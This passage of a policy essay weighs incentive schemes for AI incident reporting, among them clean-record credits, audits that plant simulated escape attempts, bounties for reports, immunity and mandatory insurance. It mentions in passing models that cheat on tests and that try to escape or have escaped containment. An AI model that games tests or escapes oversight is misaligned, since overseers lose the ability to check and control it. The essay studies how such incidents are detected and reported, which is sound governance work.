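**Ignoring incidents that the developer found and reported itself** would be a small change to a clean-record credit, but it would encourage relabeling. A developer that learned of an incident from a customer or journalist could quickly log it as its own discovery. There would also be honest disputes over who found an incident. OpenAI itself connected its models to the Hugging Face breach, but only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, so each company could reasonably claim to have found it. In the example, the credit would make noticing the incident worth only $5 million to the developer. It would also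 give the developer no reason to prevent incidents that it expected to find and report.

**Rewarding a reporting system that passes an audit** gives a developer a much stronger reason to look for incidents. Fire insurance works similarly. Trout and colleagues describe a US rating schedule that scores communities on their emergency communications, firefighters' equipment and training, and water supply. Property insurers charge less in communities with better scores, and a community does not have to report few fires to score well.

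The main objection is that developers might comply only on paper. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers have sometimes encouraged customers to avoid liability through "box-checking exercises" or by hiding information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar problem called safetywashing, in which companies satisfy formal measures without becoming meaningfully safer. For example, a developer might have an impressive incident policy, a trained response team and monitoring software, but rarely run the software.

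Auditors could test whether a developer detects and reports incidents by planting some. Trout and colleagues recommend introducing faults into AI systems to see how they respond, a practice that software companies already use. An auditor could likewise insert 100 simulated escape attempts or suspicious conversations into a developer's systems without warning. If the developer found 60 and reported 45, the auditor could estimate both its detection and reporting rates, which an incident count cannot provide. The developer might learn to recognize the planted cases, so auditors would have to keep changing them.

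**Paying for valid reports** would encourage trivial ones. A model that often cheats on tests could generate thousands of reports a month, and 5,000 reports at $10,000 each would cost $50 million. The payer could limit this by paying only for the first report of a new kind of failure. Developers might then try to make their models fail, which would be harmful in public use but useful in a well-contained test. Even $1 million might not persuade a large developer to risk bad publicity, but it might persuade outside researchers to look for failures. A developer has less to gain by staying quiet when other people are looking.

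**Counting only incidents that outsiders can verify** would remove a developer's reason to hide internal near misses, because reporting them would not affect the reward. But it would give the developer no reason to look for them. If AI incidents resembled those in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, counting only visible harm would miss about four fifths of them. Developers would also have a reason to prevent outside verification, for example by refusing researchers access.

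### Immunity and the evidence behind it

Protecting companies that report incidents has the most support in the AI incident literature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests smaller penalties for companies that discover violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. This would reward companies for looking for violations as well as reporting them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate AI incident reporting from liability and let independent bodies investigate, as in aviation.

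The objection that a waiver could excuse carelessness is stronger for AI developers than for pilots. A pilot gains nothing by misreading a clearance, but a developer may gain weeks on its competitors by skipping a safeguard. If it can then report the resulting incident without penalty, it keeps that lead. An exception for deliberate violations would help only if investigators could tell whether a developer deliberately skipped a safeguard to save time or overlooked it.

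The waiver also has to be valuable enough to encourage reporting. State fines for failing to report are small for large developers, so waiving them would have little effect. Immunity from lawsuits would be worth far more, but people harmed by a model might then go uncompensated. Abraham and colleagues avoid most of this problem by focusing on near misses, where there is nobody to compensate. They suggest liability protection or "good faith" credits for developers that disclose near misses. A developer might use such a credit to reduce a later penalty, so the credit would be valuable only to companies that expected to be penalized.

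Trout and colleagues warn that after an incident, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer to call in lawyers rather than safety engineers. They recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. An insurer that required the report would make payment conditional on an explanation, which may be more effective than promising immunity and hoping that an explanation follows.

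A law can require people to report incidents and also protect those who do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's aviation rules, which do both, and suggests a similar approach for AI. The paper also notes that the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems covers a compromised agent only if it causes harm.

The European example mostly concerns individual pilots and engineers, whereas AI laws require companies to report. An engineer at a developer may want to report a near miss that the company would rather not report, and protecting only the company would leave that engineer exposed. Wei and Heim add that the FAA runs some of its voluntary programs with labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

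Wei and Heim provide the broadest evidence, drawn from incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their main findings for AI are that a single system can rarely both encourage learning and punish wrongdoing, that people should be able to report near misses without punishment, and that companies need clear definitions of what they must report. They favor combining mandatory reports of serious harm with voluntary channels for everything else, open to users and employees as well as companies.

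Wei and Heim compared existing systems and did not test any of these features by experiment. They chose industries with well-established reporting, so industries that tried the same features and gave up are largely missing. None of the nine cases shows how AI developers would respond to money. They also excluded security incidents and whistleblowing, which matter a great deal for internal tests.

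Wei and Heim also doubt that aviation's success would carry over to AI. Only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined the confidential reporting system modeled on aviation's, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete intensely and already withhold information about how they train their models, so they might be as reluctant to join as the railroads were.

Under a voluntary system, developers could also stay silent without penalty. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the recent escapes that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting. Few governments are ready for it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information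 about near misses.

The choice of agency could matter as much as the legal duty. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. A government that had announced a $50 million safety credit would have a similar conflict. Finding a hidden incident would save it money, as it did for TVA, but the government might prefer to announce that every developer had earned the credit. A body with no stake in the program could investigate more freely.

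### The case for paying for results

A government that pays for safety work has to know which work is effective. Arbel admits nobody has yet found AI's equivalent of the three-point seat belt. A developer paid for results could choose whatever prevented the most incidents for the least money, including methods no official had thought of. A $50 million credit might also help a safety team persuade managers to delay a risky release.

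Companies can also game payments for safety work by describing research that makes a model more capable as safety research. The two are hard to separate because, as Arbel notes, many safety test scores rise with general ability. Arbel thinks an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational for companies that already spend so much on capabilities. But a company could divert the subsidy without an elaborate scheme, by relabeling a project it was going to pay for anyway.

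Cybersecurity offers some evidence that tying consequences to incidents can make people safer. Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. Companies could not lower the number of complaints by reporting fewer breaches, because the complaints came from consumers. However, these laws made breaches more damaging to companies by exposing them, whereas a company rewarded for a clean record can lose the reward by disclosing an incident.

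Insurance may also encourage prevention. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. The insured companies may have been more careful to begin with, and besides rewarding claim-free years, the insurers required security measures and gave advice.

A clean-record reward would do little to prevent the rarest disasters. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. It would earn the $50 million credit in 98 percent of years, for an average of $49 million a year. Halving the risk to 1 percent would raise that average to $49.5 million. The government would therefore spend almost $50 million a year, but the developer would gain only $500,000 a year by halving the risk. Five clean years in a row would also be weak evidence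 of which developer was safer, since the chance of such a streak is 90 percent at the higher risk and 95 percent at the lower one.

Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer they own together. A catastrophe would be hard to hide, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect its members before one happened. Each developer would also pay for the others' mistakes, so it would want the insurer to inspect its competitors closely.

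Paying for results is easier to defend when incidents are frequent enough to measure and outsiders record them without the developer's help. Self-driving car crashes come fairly close to meeting both conditions, because other drivers and the police often know about them, and California collects the mileage needed to calculate a rate. A government could pay for a low crash rate and check the company's reports against police and insurance records, but it has no comparable records of a model's failed attempts to escape from a test.
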